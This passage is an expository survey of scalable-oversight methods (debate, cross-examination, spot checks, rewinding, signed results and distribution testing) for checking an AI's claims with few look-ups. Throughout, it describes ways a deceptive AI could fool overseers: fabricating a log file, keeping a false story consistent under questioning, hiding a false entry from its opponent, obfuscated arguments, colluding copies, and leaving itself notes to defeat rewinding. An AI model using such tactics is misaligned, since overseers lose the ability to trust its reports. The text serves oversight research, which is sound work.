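A common remedy is to collect readings from many reporters and use the median. With 21 reporters, ten liars can't move the median outside the range of the honest readings. This doesn't help if the honest reporters all rely on the same broken rain gauge. Some systems also fine reporters who stray too far from the majority. This rewards agreement, so reporters have a reason to tell the truth only if they expect most others to.

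Accurate reporting may not be enough to make a proof's premises true. In October 2022, a trader drove up the market price of a thinly traded token and borrowed more than $100 million from Mango Markets, a lending platform, against his holdings. The price feeds reported real trades, and the contracts ran as written, but they relied on the false premise that the market price showed what the tokens were worth.

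### A safety case that relies on human judgment

In a *safety case*, developers set out their reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where they plan to use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The AI works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. Its developers train it through debate, aiming to make honest answers the best strategy.

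Buhl and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, name three key assumptions. Training must make the AI try the strategies that would earn high rewards, even if it would otherwise avoid them. The debate must prevent a debater from winning with a false argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find. Human judges, or models that simulate them, must reward correct answers reliably enough.

To see where the last assumption enters, imagine a debate that explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each final point. Nobody could afford to run it. Buhl and colleagues call this imaginary computation M, and split their argument in two:

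- The trained system gives nearly the same answers as M. This part is about computation, and they hope to support it with a proof.
- M's answers are mostly true. This part needs human input with "bounded systematic error with respect to reality", which no proof about debate can supply.

They expect judges' random mistakes to average out over training, so they worry only about systematic ones. To measure these, they suggest running trial debates and comparing human judgment with known answers in fields such as mathematics, though they note that the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case, and say the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques".

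Their examples of systematic error are mainly biases, appeals to emotion and failures of reasoning. A missing fact can also cause systematic error, even in judges who reason perfectly. Suppose the paper reports an experiment that the AI never ran, and the debate narrows to whether the log file shows a score of 71.2. If the AI wrote the log, the judge will see the same file whether or not the experiment took place. Every judge will make the same mistake, so averaging their answers won't remove it.

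Buhl and colleagues add a check in which the developers debate the final paper n times and use it only if it passes every time. This protects well against judges who occasionally make mistakes, but all n debates would rely on the same log. Their plan also includes debating the AI's individual actions while it works, which is more promising because an opponent could object when the AI makes up the file. For the judge to know who is right, a system that the AI can't alter would have to record the AI's actions, and the judge would need access to the record.

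### Why cross-examination is not enough

People who doubt that the bound matters in practice often point to courts, where lawyers expose liars by questioning them. Debate can include a similar *cross-examination*, in which a debater can question its opponent about earlier statements and win by showing that the answers conflict. Buhl and colleagues describe a trick that this prevents, in which a debater uses a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. For example, "tested" might mean "ran once" in one place and "passed every test" in another. A judge who sees only one of those parts won't notice the switch.

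In theory, cross-examination also makes debate much more powerful. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can get the right answer to any question in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose certificates are exponentially long. The judge can't read a certificate that long, but questioning makes the debaters commit to one, and a false certificate must contain a contradiction somewhere.

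The AI can tell a false story about the bridge without contradicting itself by describing a possible world in which the bridge is open. If the overseer asks when the van last crossed, how heavy the traffic was and what the road signs said, the AI can give the answers that would be true in that world. The bound already allows for this, because it places no limit on the number of questions.

Inventing the details of a false story takes effort, and human witnesses often get them wrong because they forget what they said or fail to work out what else their story implies. These mistakes come from computational limits, so a more capable AI should make fewer of them. An overseer should therefore not expect cross-examination to work as well on future systems as it does on people.

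Questions do help when the overseer can compare an answer with something it knows independently. If it has a photograph of the road signs and the AI hasn't seen the photograph, a question about the signs may expose a false answer. An overseer with many such facts can leave the AI unsure which of its answers can be checked. The evidence then comes from those facts, and the questions are a way of using it.

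Having a second AI argue the opposite side does not by itself confirm the premise, because that AI will say the bridge is closed whether or not it is. The second AI helps if it can produce a signed closure notice or tell the overseer which leg of the route to check.

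## Checking a claim by looking up only a few facts

An opponent who can name the disputed leg of a route lets the overseer settle the dispute with one telephone call. Many overseers have time to confirm any single fact but not every fact. An auditor can call the bank about one payment, and a lawyer can judge one clause of a long contract. Their gap is computational under the unlimited-time test, since they could eventually look everything up. But the proofs that make up for a shortage of computing time let the verifier read its whole input, and reading the input is the part that takes these overseers too long.

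### A ledger of 1,024 payments

Suppose a ledger lists n = 1,024 payments. An entry is false if the payment did not happen as recorded, and the overseer can check any entry by calling the bank. The bank is the oracle, and each call is a query. The AI already knows which entries are false.

If the AI claims that some entry is false, it can name entry 389, and the overseer can confirm the claim with one call. If the AI claims that *no* entry is false, naming an entry doesn't help. Any entry the overseer skips could be false, so the overseer needs all 1,024 calls to be certain.

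Accepting a small risk of error only slightly reduces the number of calls the overseer needs. Suppose the overseer makes at most k calls and rejects a perfect ledger with probability a. Now suppose one of the n entries, chosen at random, is false, and the AI says exactly what it would have said about the perfect ledger. The overseer can notice a difference only if it calls about that entry, which happens with probability at most k/n. It therefore accepts the false claim with probability at least 1 − a − k/n. With 100 calls and a = 0, this lower bound is about 90%. Reducing it to 5% would take 973 calls, however long the overseer talks with the AI.

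### Relativisation

The sum-check protocol fails at its last step here, although it looks like the right tool because "no entry is false" means that a sum of 1,024 terms is 0.

Take a ledger of only four entries, labelled by x and y, which are each 0 or 1. Let f(x, y) be 1 if the entry is false and 0 otherwise. The protocol needs a polynomial g that agrees with f on the four entries and also has values at other numbers. At the end, the overseer has to compute g at a random point such as (7, 5), where the bank has no payment on record. The simplest such polynomial gives

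g(7, 5) = 24 f(0, 0) − 30 f(0, 1) − 28 f(1, 0) + 35 f(1, 1),

so the overseer needs all four entries to compute it. With 1,024 entries, it would usually need all 1,024. If it asked the AI for the value instead, a lying AI could supply whatever number fitted its earlier messages.

A theorem about proofs *relativises* if it stays true when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Suppose the oracle is a ledger whose labels are m bits long, so it has 2ᵐ entries. A machine with polynomial memory can check the entries one at a time to find out whether any is false. A polynomial-time verifier can look up only polynomially many, and by the k/n bound no conversation with a single prover can make up for the entries it doesn't look up. IP and PSPACE therefore differ when the oracle is a suitable ledger. They also differ, with probability one,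 when the oracle's answers are random.

This matters for oversight because human judgment is more like a set of facts to look up than a formula. You can ask a lawyer whether clause 12 is fair, but you can't ask how fair a point between clauses is. Chen and colleagues cite the view of UK AISI's alignment team that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises, meaning that it still holds when the parties can query an arbitrary black box. This is a rule of thumb, since methods like sum-check are still available when the checker is a program whose workings are open.

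### When every answer matters

In practice, the AI can do the whole computation, and the overseer wants to check it with much less work. A *succinct argument* lets a verifier check a computation with far less work than doing it, and only has to withstand cheating provers with limited computing power. In the random oracle model (ROM), the oracle is a function chosen at random and then fixed. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no succinct argument covers every computation that queries such an oracle, even if the prover and verifier can exchange messages.

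Chen and colleagues explain the intuition that if a computation asks the oracle many questions and its output depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. For example, the AI might claim that the number of false entries in the ledger is odd. Switching any one entry between true and false changes whether that number is odd, so an overseer who skips an entry cannot tell whether the claim is true.

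The theorem covers a single prover and all computations. The overseer can get around it by bringing in a second AI that argues the other side, or by restricting itself to computations or oracles with helpful structure.

### Ten halvings and one call

Suppose one AI, Alice, claims that the number of false entries is odd, and another, Bob, claims that it is even. They debate, and the overseer judges.

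1. Alice says, for each half of the ledger, whether its number of false entries is odd or even. Her answers have to fit her overall claim, so one must be odd and the other even.
2. Bob picks the half that he says she has got wrong.
3. Alice splits those 512 entries in half and answers again, and Bob picks again.
4. After ten halvings one entry is left, and Alice has committed herself on whether it is false. The judge calls the bank about that entry. If Alice is right about it, she wins.

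If Alice's overall claim is wrong, at least one of her two answers is wrong at every stage, and Bob can keep picking a wrong one until a check with the bank shows the error. If her claim is right, she can answer truthfully throughout, and any entry Bob leads the judge to will match her answer.

Without Bob, the judge would have to pick the halves at random. If Alice is lying, she needs to give only one wrong answer at each stage, so the judge would pick the half with the wrong answer at all ten stages with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024.

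The table gives the number of calls the overseer needs to be certain, assuming that the debaters know every entry and play well.

| Claim about the ledger | One AI | Two AIs in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Some entry is false | 1 | 1 |
| At least 20 entries are false | 20 | 1 |
| No entry is false | 1,024 | 1 |
| The number of false entries is odd | 1,024 | 1 |

In a debate over the second claim, Alice names 20 entries and Bob points to one that he says is correct. For the third claim, Bob names an entry that he says is false.

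### Debate with any oracle

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018), which proposed debate, proved a general version of this, DEBATE = PSPACE, where DEBATE is the class of problems that a polynomial-time judge can settle by listening to two perfect debaters. Every problem in PSPACE can be written as a question of the form "Is there an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂, and so on, such that φ holds?", where φ is an easily checked condition. The debaters take turns, one choosing the x's and the other the y's, and the judge then checks φ once, for the values they chose.

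All those values are ordinary 0s and 1s. If φ includes calls to the bank, the judge looks up only real entries and never needs the value at a point like (7, 5). The proof therefore works with any oracle, so DEBATE = PSPACE relativises.

Perfect play could take exponentially many steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, where the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps even if its opponent uses exponentially many. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 forum post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, illustrates the method with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher gives an AI a plan:

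- Search the literature for studies.
- Drop any study with clear methodological flaws.
- Keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks.
- Run the statistics.

Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of human judgment, and the plan may call for thousands of such judgments. Alice writes out every step of carrying out the plan, and wherever a step calls for a judgment, she predicts what a human expert would say. Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge checks that step, asking a human expert at most one question, and decides the debate based on the result.

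This meets the target of asking people only a constant number of questions, and the honest AI does at most a logarithmic factor more work than carrying out the plan requires. The same method works if the AI also has to devise the plan. Alice first presents her plan with a justification, and Bob can attack any step of the plan or the justification.

Experts don't always agree, so the 2023 paper also covers oracles that answer at random. In this case, Alice predicts a probability, for example that 70% of experts would call the flaw clear, and the debaters flip coins together to draw an answer with that probability. If Bob challenges the 70%, the judge asks the oracle several times and compares its answers with Alice's figure.

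### Counting the bits a judge reads

A judge that makes only one call still has to follow the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measured this burden with *debate query complexity*, the smallest number of bits a judge has to read to decide correctly, whatever the dishonest debater does. It counts bits of the input, such as ledger entries, and bits of the debaters' messages. It doesn't count messages the judge doesn't read or any of the debaters' work.

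In the halving debate, the judge reads ten one-bit answers from Alice (her answer for one half fixes the other), ten one-bit choices from Bob and one ledger entry, which makes 21 bits. A form of cross-examination needs only 13. The odd-or-even computation is written as a circuit of 1,023 steps, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes 10 bits, then Alice's result for that step and its two inputs. At most two of the 13 bits are ledger entries.

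If a circuit of s steps can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and letting it choose at random what to read can lower this minimum by at most about three bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading on the order of log n bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a helpful string of polynomial length added for each input size.

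The paper says that an input of a million bits would take only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum for a problem that depends on every bit. For a circuit of n² steps, where n is the number of input bits, the paper's upper limit is 43 queries. That is still very few, but it shows that the constant factor in "order of log n" depends on how hard the problem is.

Nobody knows how far the true numbers lie below these upper limits. Proving that some explicit problem in NP needs log₂ n + 6 bits would show that it requires circuits of at least 8n steps. The best proven lower bound for such problems is about 5n, so this proof would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

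For oversight, the more serious limitation is that these theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the numbers hold for debaters with realistic limits, and how questions to a human judge would change the count. Checking a bit that records whether a payment happened takes one call, but an expert might need an afternoon to check one that records whether a clinical trial was well designed.

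### What the opponent and the judge must know

In all these results, debate reduces the judge's calls by requiring an opponent who already knows the facts. In the halving debate, a single entry that Bob doesn't know can force him to guess which half Alice got wrong. When the claim is that no entry is false, Bob can succeed without knowing every entry. Suppose he knows 900 of the 1,024 entries and Alice has one false entry. If it is placed at random, he misses it about 12% of the time. If Alice knows which entries he has seen, she can put it among the others, and he always misses it.

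The opponent also has to try to win. Chen and colleagues object that the two AIs need the right incentives and equal abilities, and they worry most about the assumption that one of them is truthful. Two copies of the same model might instead agree on a false story.

The judge has to be able to confirm the one entry still in dispute, which it cannot do if the bank has lost the record.

### When AIs know things that people do not

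Doubly-efficient debate also assumes that the whole computation breaks down into steps a person can judge, and that an AI can feasibly write them all out. An AI trained on vast amounts of text may instead rely on shortcuts that no person uses, and explaining them in human terms could take far too long.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models this with two oracles. The human oracle answers yes, no or "I don't know". The AI oracle, which stands for a debater's trained intuition, gives the same answer whenever the human oracle says yes or no, and also answers some questions that people cannot. The model assumes that any answer from the AI oracle can be expanded, with some extra work, into a longer series of steps that people can judge. Under that assumption, the gap between the oracles is still computational.

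Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that rely on AI intuition, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person could judge. Writing out the full argument takes a million steps. The debaters can try to expand only the step that Bob challenges, which takes about 2,000 steps in total.

This fails because Alice can now lie about what she knows. Suppose the debate is over whether a very large number N is prime, when N is actually the product of two secret primes. Alice divides the possible factors into a million intervals and claims to know that each one contains no factor of N. A quick test shows that N is not prime, so Bob knows that at least one of her claims is false. But finding the factors is computationally hard, and neither of them knows which interval to check. At most two of the million claims are false, so a random challenge has at most a two-in-a-million chance of finding one. Researchers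 call this an *obfuscated argument*.

Brown-Cohen and Irving consider letting Bob test whether Alice has the knowledge she claims. He multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice the same kind of question about the product. If the copy claims that an interval has no factor when it contains one, he reveals his primes. A commenter objected that the copy could say it doesn't know, and according to the reply, nobody knew how to complete this protocol. For some problems, it is also hard to generate a realistic question together with its answer. For example, cryptographers design proof-of-work puzzles so that finding any solution takes a long search.

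A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, was designed to avoid obfuscated arguments. It requires several independent pieces of evidence for a claim and an estimator with more computing power than the prover. UK AISI lists improving it among its open problems and says that every debate protocol so far is insufficient in some way.

### Spot checks

An overseer without a trustworthy opponent can still check a few entries at random. If at least 1% of the entries are false, each random look-up misses them with probability at most 0.99. The chance that 299 independent look-ups all miss is then at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%, and 299 is the smallest number that brings this bound below 5%. That number is the same whether the ledger has 1,024 entries or a billion.

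A sample with no false entries is good evidence that fewer than 1% of all the entries are false. That is enough to support a claim that a few errors wouldn't change, such as that most payments went to registered suppliers, if the true share is well above half. It does little to show whether the number of false entries is odd, or whether even one payment went to a criminal.

Chen and colleagues call a computation *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. Their most efficient protocol for checking such a computation works as follows.

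1. The AI carries out the whole computation and lists every question it asked the oracle, with the answer. It sends the overseer a *hash* of the list, a short fingerprint. As far as cryptographers know, the AI cannot feasibly find another list with the same fingerprint.
2. It proves, with a standard cryptographic method, that it knows a list that matches the fingerprint and that the computation gives the claimed output with the answers on that list.
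3. The overseer picks 2/ε positions at random. The AI reveals those parts of the list, and the overseer puts each question to the oracle and compares the answers.

If the claimed output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong, because the computation would otherwise have given the right output. The chance that 2/ε random checks all miss the wrong answers is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14%. For ε = 1%, the procedure takes 200 look-ups. Repeating it lowers the risk further.

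The fingerprint has to come before the overseer chooses which positions to check. Otherwise, the AI could give true answers wherever the overseer looked and false ones everywhere else.

A single-message proof that anyone can check later faces a stricter limit. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) shows that even for robust computations, a verifier who makes far fewer look-ups than the computation cannot reduce the error of such a proof to a negligible level. The argument starts with an oracle that always answers 1, then changes answers the verifier doesn't look at until most answers are 0 and the claim is false. An overseer who talks to the AI and chooses which positions to check after seeing the fingerprint avoids this problem.

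Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is human judgment, because people make mistakes and an output that depends on every single judgment isn't very useful. They suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer, which helps only against mistakes that those people don't share.

Some high-stakes tasks are fragile in ways that adding more judges won't fix. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gained enormous power by placing a few key phrases in laws he drafted. A spot check of 1% of the clauses would probably have missed them. UK AISI, discussing a similar condition in prover-estimator debate, expects most real computations to contain at least one step where a mistake could ruin the result. Nobody has yet tested which realistic oversight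 tasks are robust enough for these protocols.

### One look-up at an unusual point

Chen and colleagues' other protocol makes no assumption about the computation but needs an oracle that is a polynomial of low degree. The AI commits to one polynomial, G, that encodes its questions and another, F, that encodes the answers. The overseer picks a random number u, gets G(u) and F(u) from the AI, and asks the oracle whether F(u) is the right answer to G(u). If F encodes any wrong answer, F(u) will be wrong for all but a few values of u, so a single look-up almost certainly exposes the error.

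Any database can be turned into such an oracle, but the bank then has to answer questions about payment (7, 5) by combining its entries as the formula for g does, which in general means going through the whole ledger. A bank's computer may reasonably do this if the overseer trusts it to do the sum, but a person whose judgment serves as the oracle cannot answer such a question.

### Restoring the AI to a saved state

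An overseer that runs the AI on its own machines can return it to an earlier state, which is impossible with a human witness. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the overseer saves the AI's state, asks about one entry on the AI's list, then restores the saved state and asks about another. The restored AI has no memory of the earlier question, so its answer about entry 389 cannot depend on what the overseer asked about entry 512. Its answers are therefore as fixed as if it had written them all down beforehand, and the protocol needs no cryptographic fingerprint.

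For ε-robust computations, the verifier needs on the order of 1/ε look-ups. The guarantee holds even against an AI with unlimited computing power and doesn't require an honest opponent. The verifier has to read the whole description of the computation once before the first check, but it can reuse that work for later inputs.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a simple classifier of handwritten digits as the oracle. The computations made between 256 and about 67 million calls to the classifier, and the verifier needed a median of about 76. Checking became faster than redoing the computation at around seven million calls, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. The researchers set the chance of accepting a false claim at 2⁻⁴⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. For 76 random look-ups to have so small a chance of missing every wrong answer, about 30% of the answers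 would have to be wrong, so the test computations must have been very tolerant of errors. With a tolerance of 1%, the same certainty would take about 2,760 look-ups.

The guarantee fails if the AI can store anything somewhere the overseer doesn't restore. An AI that can write to a shared file or send a message to another system could leave itself a note about the questions it has already answered. Rewinding is therefore much easier to trust for a model in a sealed environment than for an agent with internet access.

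### Checking without seeing the data

Sometimes the AI's facts are confidential. Suppose a company's AI has designed a drug molecule, and a prospective partner wants to know whether the molecule passes certain laboratory tests. To run the tests itself, the partner would need a sample, which would reveal the structure that the company wants to keep secret. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that, in general, an overseer cannot check such claims without learning the secret, even if it may spend as much time as the whole computation takes, or considerably more.

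Suppose a table has 2ᵐ rows, one for each possible molecule, and m columns, one for each test. Every cell is a random 0 or 1, and 0 means that the molecule passes the test. The AI claims that some molecule passes every test. In about 37% of such tables, no row is all zeros, so the claim is false. A cheating AI can then pick a row at random and respond exactly as an honest AI would if that row were all zeros. The overseer can detect this only by looking at that row, which requires knowing which molecule it belongs to. Any overseer who reliably catches the cheating AI will therefore also learn from an honest AI which molecule passes every test.

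Debate doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell it to the judge. If only one of them knows it, the judge and the other debater together are in the same position as a single overseer, so the same argument applies.

Chiesa and colleagues get around this with signatures. The laboratory signs each result together with the question it answers. The AI then proves cryptographically that it holds a complete set of signed results that supports its claim, without showing any of them. The overseer makes no look-ups. The method works for every computation, including fragile ones, and needs no opponent. In the ledger example, the bank would sign its answer about each of the 1,024 payments, and the AI could then prove, without the overseer making any calls, that none of the payments was false.

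As with the road authority's notice, the overseer has to trust the signer and the secrecy of its key. Someone also has to produce and sign every answer the computation uses. A bank's computer can sign 1,024 records in an instant. If the oracle is a doctor's judgment, the doctor has to make and sign each judgment, so the method saves the overseer's time but not the doctor's. In a debate, the AIs predict what the doctor would say, and the doctor has to answer at most the one question still in dispute.

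## Checking conclusions drawn from more data than the overseer has

Spot checks work on a fixed record, where the overseer can pick any entry and look it up. But many conclusions are about a source that keeps producing new cases, such as the patients a hospital admits or the questions people ask a chatbot. The overseer can't choose which of these cases it sees, and collecting each one may cost money.

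Suppose an AI has studied a million patient records and the overseer can obtain only a few hundred. This gap is informational by the unlimited-time test, because a few hundred records may fit both a true conclusion and a false one, however long the overseer studies them. But unlike the overseer with last week's table, this overseer has some evidence of its own from the right source. For some conclusions, it can make up for most of the missing records by questioning the AI.

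### Is this rule nearly the best?

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) considers a client who pays a company to train a model on data the client doesn't have. The company could prove that it ran the training program as promised, but the proof would not reveal whether the data was skewed. Training can also produce a bad model even when the data and the computation are both flawless. The client therefore needs to check the trained model directly.

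Let each case be a pair (x, y), where x is a patient's record and y is 1 if the patient returns to hospital within a month and 0 otherwise. A rule h predicts y from x, and its *loss* L(h) is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. The AI picks h from a fixed class of rules H and claims that

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε,

where L(H) is the lowest loss that any rule in the class can achieve. Completeness and soundness have to hold for every possible source of cases, and soundness has to hold against an AI with unlimited computing power.

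The overseer can estimate L(h), the error rate of the proposed rule h, by testing h on fresh cases. Estimating it to within ε takes a number of cases that grows like 1/ε² and doesn't depend on how complicated the class is. If the overseer already knows that some rule in the class makes almost no mistakes, this estimate is enough to check whether h is close to the best rule in the class. Finding a good rule without help takes a number of cases that grows with the class's *VC dimension* d, the size of the largest set of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. Since d can be arbitrarily large, checking a proposed rule can take arbitrarily fewer cases than finding one.

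Usually nobody knows how accurate the best rule in a class is. A rule that is wrong 15% of the time could be good or poor compared with the others, so the overseer also needs evidence that no other rule in the class does much better.

For simple classes, the AI can supply this evidence as a *certificate of loss*. Suppose every patient has a risk score and each rule is a cutoff, predicting a return to hospital for scores at or above it. The AI proposes a cutoff of 0.5 and says that it makes two kinds of mistake:

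- 12% of all patients score below 0.5 and do return.
- 12% of all patients score 0.5 or more and don't return.

Lowering the cutoff might fix some mistakes of the first kind, but it fixes none of the second kind. Raising it does the reverse. So if the AI's figures are right, every cutoff is wrong for at least 12% of patients. The AI's cutoff is wrong for 24%, at most twice the lowest possible error rate.

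The overseer checks the two figures on its own patients. With 10,000 patients, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, puts both estimates within 1.5 percentage points of the truth with probability at least 95%. An AI that exaggerates the two figures to make its rule look good will probably fail this check.

### Where checking saves data

Checking a single cutoff saves the overseer no data, since it could find a good one itself with about as many patients. Checking does save data when there are many cutoffs, such as one for each of d clinics. Learning them takes on the order of d cases. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that checking them takes only about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the overseer accepts a rule with up to twice the lowest loss plus ε. With 10,000 clinics, that is roughly 100 cases instead of 10,000, before constants. The overseer tests whether its cases are spread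 over all the groups of mistakes in the proportions the AI claims, without checking each clinic's figures separately. This takes far fewer cases than estimating each proportion.

The factor of two doesn't explain the saving, because an overseer working alone still needs about d cases to find a rule that meets the weaker standard.

They also construct a class of rules for which the AI's help saves the overseer almost no data. Each rule labels exactly half of all possible cases 0 and the other half 1. Suppose the correct label is always 1. The best rule is then the one that labels the rarest cases 0, and the overseer has to learn which cases are rare to recognise it. This takes on the order of d cases whatever the AI says, about as many as learning the rule without the AI.

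When nothing is known about the best rule, there is a limit to how far checking can reduce the data needed. Mutreja et al. (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, prove that the checker needs at least on the order of √d examples for classes of VC dimension d, and give a protocol that matches this bound for rules made of several intervals on a line. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds classes of yes-or-no functions for which checking takes fewer resources than learning.

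The AI may also have a better kind of data. Suppose it can test any molecule it chooses, while the overseer gets results only for random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show how the overseer can ask the AI for the results it needs to run a learning method that relies on chosen tests. Their approach works for a broad class of functions that includes decision trees. The overseer arranges its questions so that it already knows some of the answers, and the AI can't tell which. An AI that invents results is likely to contradict a known answer. The guarantee assumes that the random molecules are drawn evenly from all the possibilities.

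### Facts about the source itself

The same approach works for questions that involve no prediction, such as how many kinds of question a chatbot's users ask. Chiesa and Gur (2017) began this research in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*. The AI claims that a source has some property. With probability at least two thirds, the overseer must accept the claim if it is true, and reject it if the source is far, in total variation distance, from every source that has the property.

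One example is the claim that a source of whole numbers never produces two neighbours, so that if 57 can occur, 56 and 58 cannot. The overseer draws a few numbers, secretly adds 1 to each with probability one half, and asks the AI for the originals. If the claim is true, the AI can always work them out. If the source often produces neighbours, the AI sometimes has to guess whether a 57 is an original or a shifted 56, and will soon guess wrong. The number of samples the overseer needs doesn't grow with n, the size of the range of possible numbers, whereas an overseer without the AI needs roughly √n samples.

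*Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) covers every property that stays the same when the possible outcomes are relabelled. These include the number of outcomes that occur, the entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the source is) and the distance from a source that produces every outcome equally often. For N possible outcomes, estimating these quantities without help takes on the order of N/log N samples, while checking someone else's estimates takes about √N. With a million outcomes, that is very roughly 70,000 samples to estimate and 1,000 to check.

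The earlier protocol could take an honest AI an impractical amount of time. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2023) reduced that time to little more than the AI needs to study the source. The overseer mixes its real samples with made-up ones, drawn uniformly at random from all N possible outcomes, and doesn't tell the AI which are which. An outcome with probability 3/N should turn up about three times as often among the real samples as among the made-up ones. If the AI exaggerates how common some outcomes are, it must do so without knowing which samples are real, and the overseer can compare its figures with the actual mix.

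In a 2025 conference paper, Herman and Rothblum extended checking to a much wider range of properties, but the guarantee holds only if the AI's computing power is limited.

### Proving a difference with 20 samples

Suppose a chatbot's developers tested it on a public set of questions, and an AI claims that real users ask very different ones. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, give a protocol that can check this with very few samples:

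1. The overseer secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the overseer takes a fresh question from a user. If it lands tails, it takes a random question from the test set.
2. It shows the question to the AI and asks where it came from.
3. An honest AI answers "a user" if the question is at least as common among users as in the test set, and "the test set" otherwise.
4. The overseer checks the answer against the coin.

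If the total variation distance between the two sources is TV, this strategy is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, and no other strategy does better. When the distance is at least 0.8, the honest AI is therefore right at least 90% of the time. When it is 0.1 or less, no AI can be right more than 55% of the time, because most questions are about as likely to come from either source.

Suppose the overseer plays 20 rounds and accepts if the AI gets at least 16 right. It then accepts a true claim with probability at least 95.7% and a false one with probability at most 1.9%. The overseer needs at most 20 user questions, however many kinds of question exist. Without the AI, it would need on the order of N/log N samples to tell such cases apart.

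The two-worlds bound doesn't rule this out, because an honest AI knows something related to the overseer's private samples. Canonne and colleagues extend the method to showing that a source is far from every member of a family of sources, if the family is simple enough to learn from few samples.

The AI can win by using any difference between the user questions and the test questions, however trivial. For example, if the overseer leaves typing errors in the user questions but removes them from the test questions, the AI can tell them apart by their spelling.

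### Proving a match

Now suppose the AI claims the opposite, that users ask the same questions as the test set. In this example, the test set covers a million kinds of question equally, and if the claim is false, users ask only a random half of those kinds.

The overseer collects 100 user questions. In either world, if all 100 are of different kinds, they are a random selection from the million kinds, so the overseer can learn something only if a kind repeats. There are 4,950 pairs of questions, and in the false world each pair matches with probability one in 500,000, so the chance of any repeat is below 1%. The total variation distance between the overseer's evidence in the two worlds is therefore below 1%, and by the two-worlds bound the overseer's two error rates add up to at least 99%.

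Repeats become likely only at around a thousand samples, the square root of a million. Chiesa and Gur prove that checking this claim requires on the order of √N samples, however long the AI's proof is, and Canonne and colleagues show that using several AIs doesn't help. About √N samples are also enough to check any property if the AI sends a complete description of the source and the overseer tests the samples against that description.

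The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, except in N/log N.

| Claim | Overseer's samples without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| These d cutoffs have at most about twice the lowest loss | d | √d |
| This rule is nearly the best in the hard class | d | d |
| The source has this entropy | N/log N | √N |
| The source matches a known, even spread | √N | √N |
| The source is far from a known spread, rather than close to it | N/log N | Constant |

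The savings in samples often depend on the overseer keeping its coin tosses secret. In the guessing game, an AI that sees the coin will always win. Chiesa and Gur prove that if the overseer reveals its coin tosses as it makes them, the number of samples multiplied by the number of bits exchanged must be at least on the order of the number of samples needed without an AI. Herman's *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties* (2024) studies protocols in which the tosses are revealed. According to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026), his protocol takes about N^(2/3) samples when there are N possible outcomes, which is 10,000 samples for a million outcomes. The 2026 paper studies how to keep the overseer's samples secret too. The overseer gives its samples directly to the AI in the guessing game, which is a problem if they are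 patients' records.

### Checking a model's test score

A developer may claim that its model answers 90% of users' questions correctly. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) separates the effort of collecting a question from the effort of judging the answer, which may need an expert.

Let g be the gap between the largest error in the claimed score that the overseer will tolerate and the smallest it must catch. The overseer collects about 1/g² questions. The developer marks every answer right or wrong, and the overseer checks that the marks average out to the claimed score. If the true score is too low, at least about a fraction g of the marks must be false, so re-marking about 1/g answers at random will probably expose one. For a gap of two percentage points, that means about 2,500 questions but only 50 expert judgments, ignoring constant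 factors.

Couteau and colleagues prove that no conversation can reduce the number of questions needed below the order of 1/g², unless the true score is close to 0 or 100%. The developer's help reduces the amount of judging, but not the number of questions to collect.

If a program generates the questions from random numbers, the two sides can refer to any question by its number instead of storing or sending the full question. The random numbers have to come from someone trustworthy or from a public lottery. But a good score on generated questions may be weak evidence of performance on real ones.

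Honest markers also disagree, but Couteau and colleagues' method still works if g is more than twice the average disagreement. If the two sides disagree on 1% of answers and g is 5 points, the overseer needs about 56 judgments instead of 20, again ignoring constant factors.

### When the AI supplies the samples

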